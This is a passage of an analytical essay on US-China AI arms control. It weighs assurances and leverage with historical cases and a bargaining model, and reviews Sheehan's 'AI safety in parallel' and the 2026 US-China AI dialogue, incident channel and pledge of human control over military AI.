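Only an assurance directly addresses the weaker state's fear of what will happen after it disarms. Written promises from the feared state have a poor record. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads left over from the Soviet Union. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine could not have used the warheads immediately, because Moscow controlled the launch codes, but other states still have reason to be wary of giving up arms in return for a promise.

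An assurance that ended the Cuban missile crisis lasted much longer. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy said the United States would not invade the island. He also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and did so within six months. The United States went on trying to undermine Cuba's government but never invaded. Washington had more reason to keep its word than it would have had with a disarmed opponent, because the Soviet Union could still retaliate elsewhere.

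China would likewise keep its nuclear weapons and its control of rare earths under almost any agreement. Both make an American promise not to attack Chinese data centres more believable. They add less credibility to a promise not to demand deeper cuts, since China could hardly threaten nuclear war over every new limit on chips. China would probably also want assurances about Taiwan, which American leaders would find much harder to give than money.

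### Should leverage come first?

Many American officials and analysts would object to offering any of these terms now. China may see no reason to accept a limit while it thinks it can catch up, and it could take the benefits of a weak agreement while it kept building. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi may be about as much as relations between the two countries allow. Anthropic expects China to be more willing to negotiate if the American lead grows.

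The Washington conference supports this view up to a point. Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of American capital ship tonnage because the United States could outbuild it and could offer to scrap unfinished battleships in return.

The bargaining example also shows why leverage could help. With a 0.4 chance of winning, the weaker state would rather fight than accept a cut to 0.2, because no single payment was large enough. If its chance had first fallen to 0.3, fighting would be worth only 100 to it. Accepting the cut to 0.2 would leave it with 40 in later periods, so a payment of 60 today would be enough.

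But the weaker state can see its position getting worse. With a 0.4 chance of winning, fighting now is worth 150 to it. Waiting until that chance falls to 0.3 is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, so it will wait only if it also gets at least 70 of the present prize in the meantime. A stronger state that builds up leverage and offers nothing therefore risks provoking the conflict it hopes to avoid. Nuclear weapons make fighting much more destructive than in the example, but China could also respond by cutting off minerals or hiding chips before anyone counted them.

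In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", which would avoid this bargain. Each country would adopt safeguards for its own security, whatever the other did, and treat binding agreements as a bonus. The two would share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. Some of these techniques might also help a rival build better models, but Sheehan thinks it would be worth giving even an adversary a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

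Sheehan also says the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that regarded safety as a concession would make a half-hearted effort. This is a good argument about research and testing, where effort is hard to measure. It applies less to chips, because inspectors can count them whether or not their owner is sincere. Under parallel measures, neither side accepts a limit set by the other, so there is little to defect from. For the same reason, these measures would not stop a country from building a system that it considered safe and its rival considered threatening. Sheehan accepts that they may prove insufficient.

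### The US-China AI dialogue in late 2026

The official talks so far resemble Sheehan's approach more than an arms agreement. The two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. They held the first dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

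The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the US-China AI dialogue would include sharing testing methods. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had yet explained who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by VOA, thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger for an alert. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents.

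After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise applies equally to both countries and requires neither to give up any hardware. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

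Trump also publicly rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported, although Washington had restricted Chinese companies' overseas computing only days earlier. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business is mainly tariffs.
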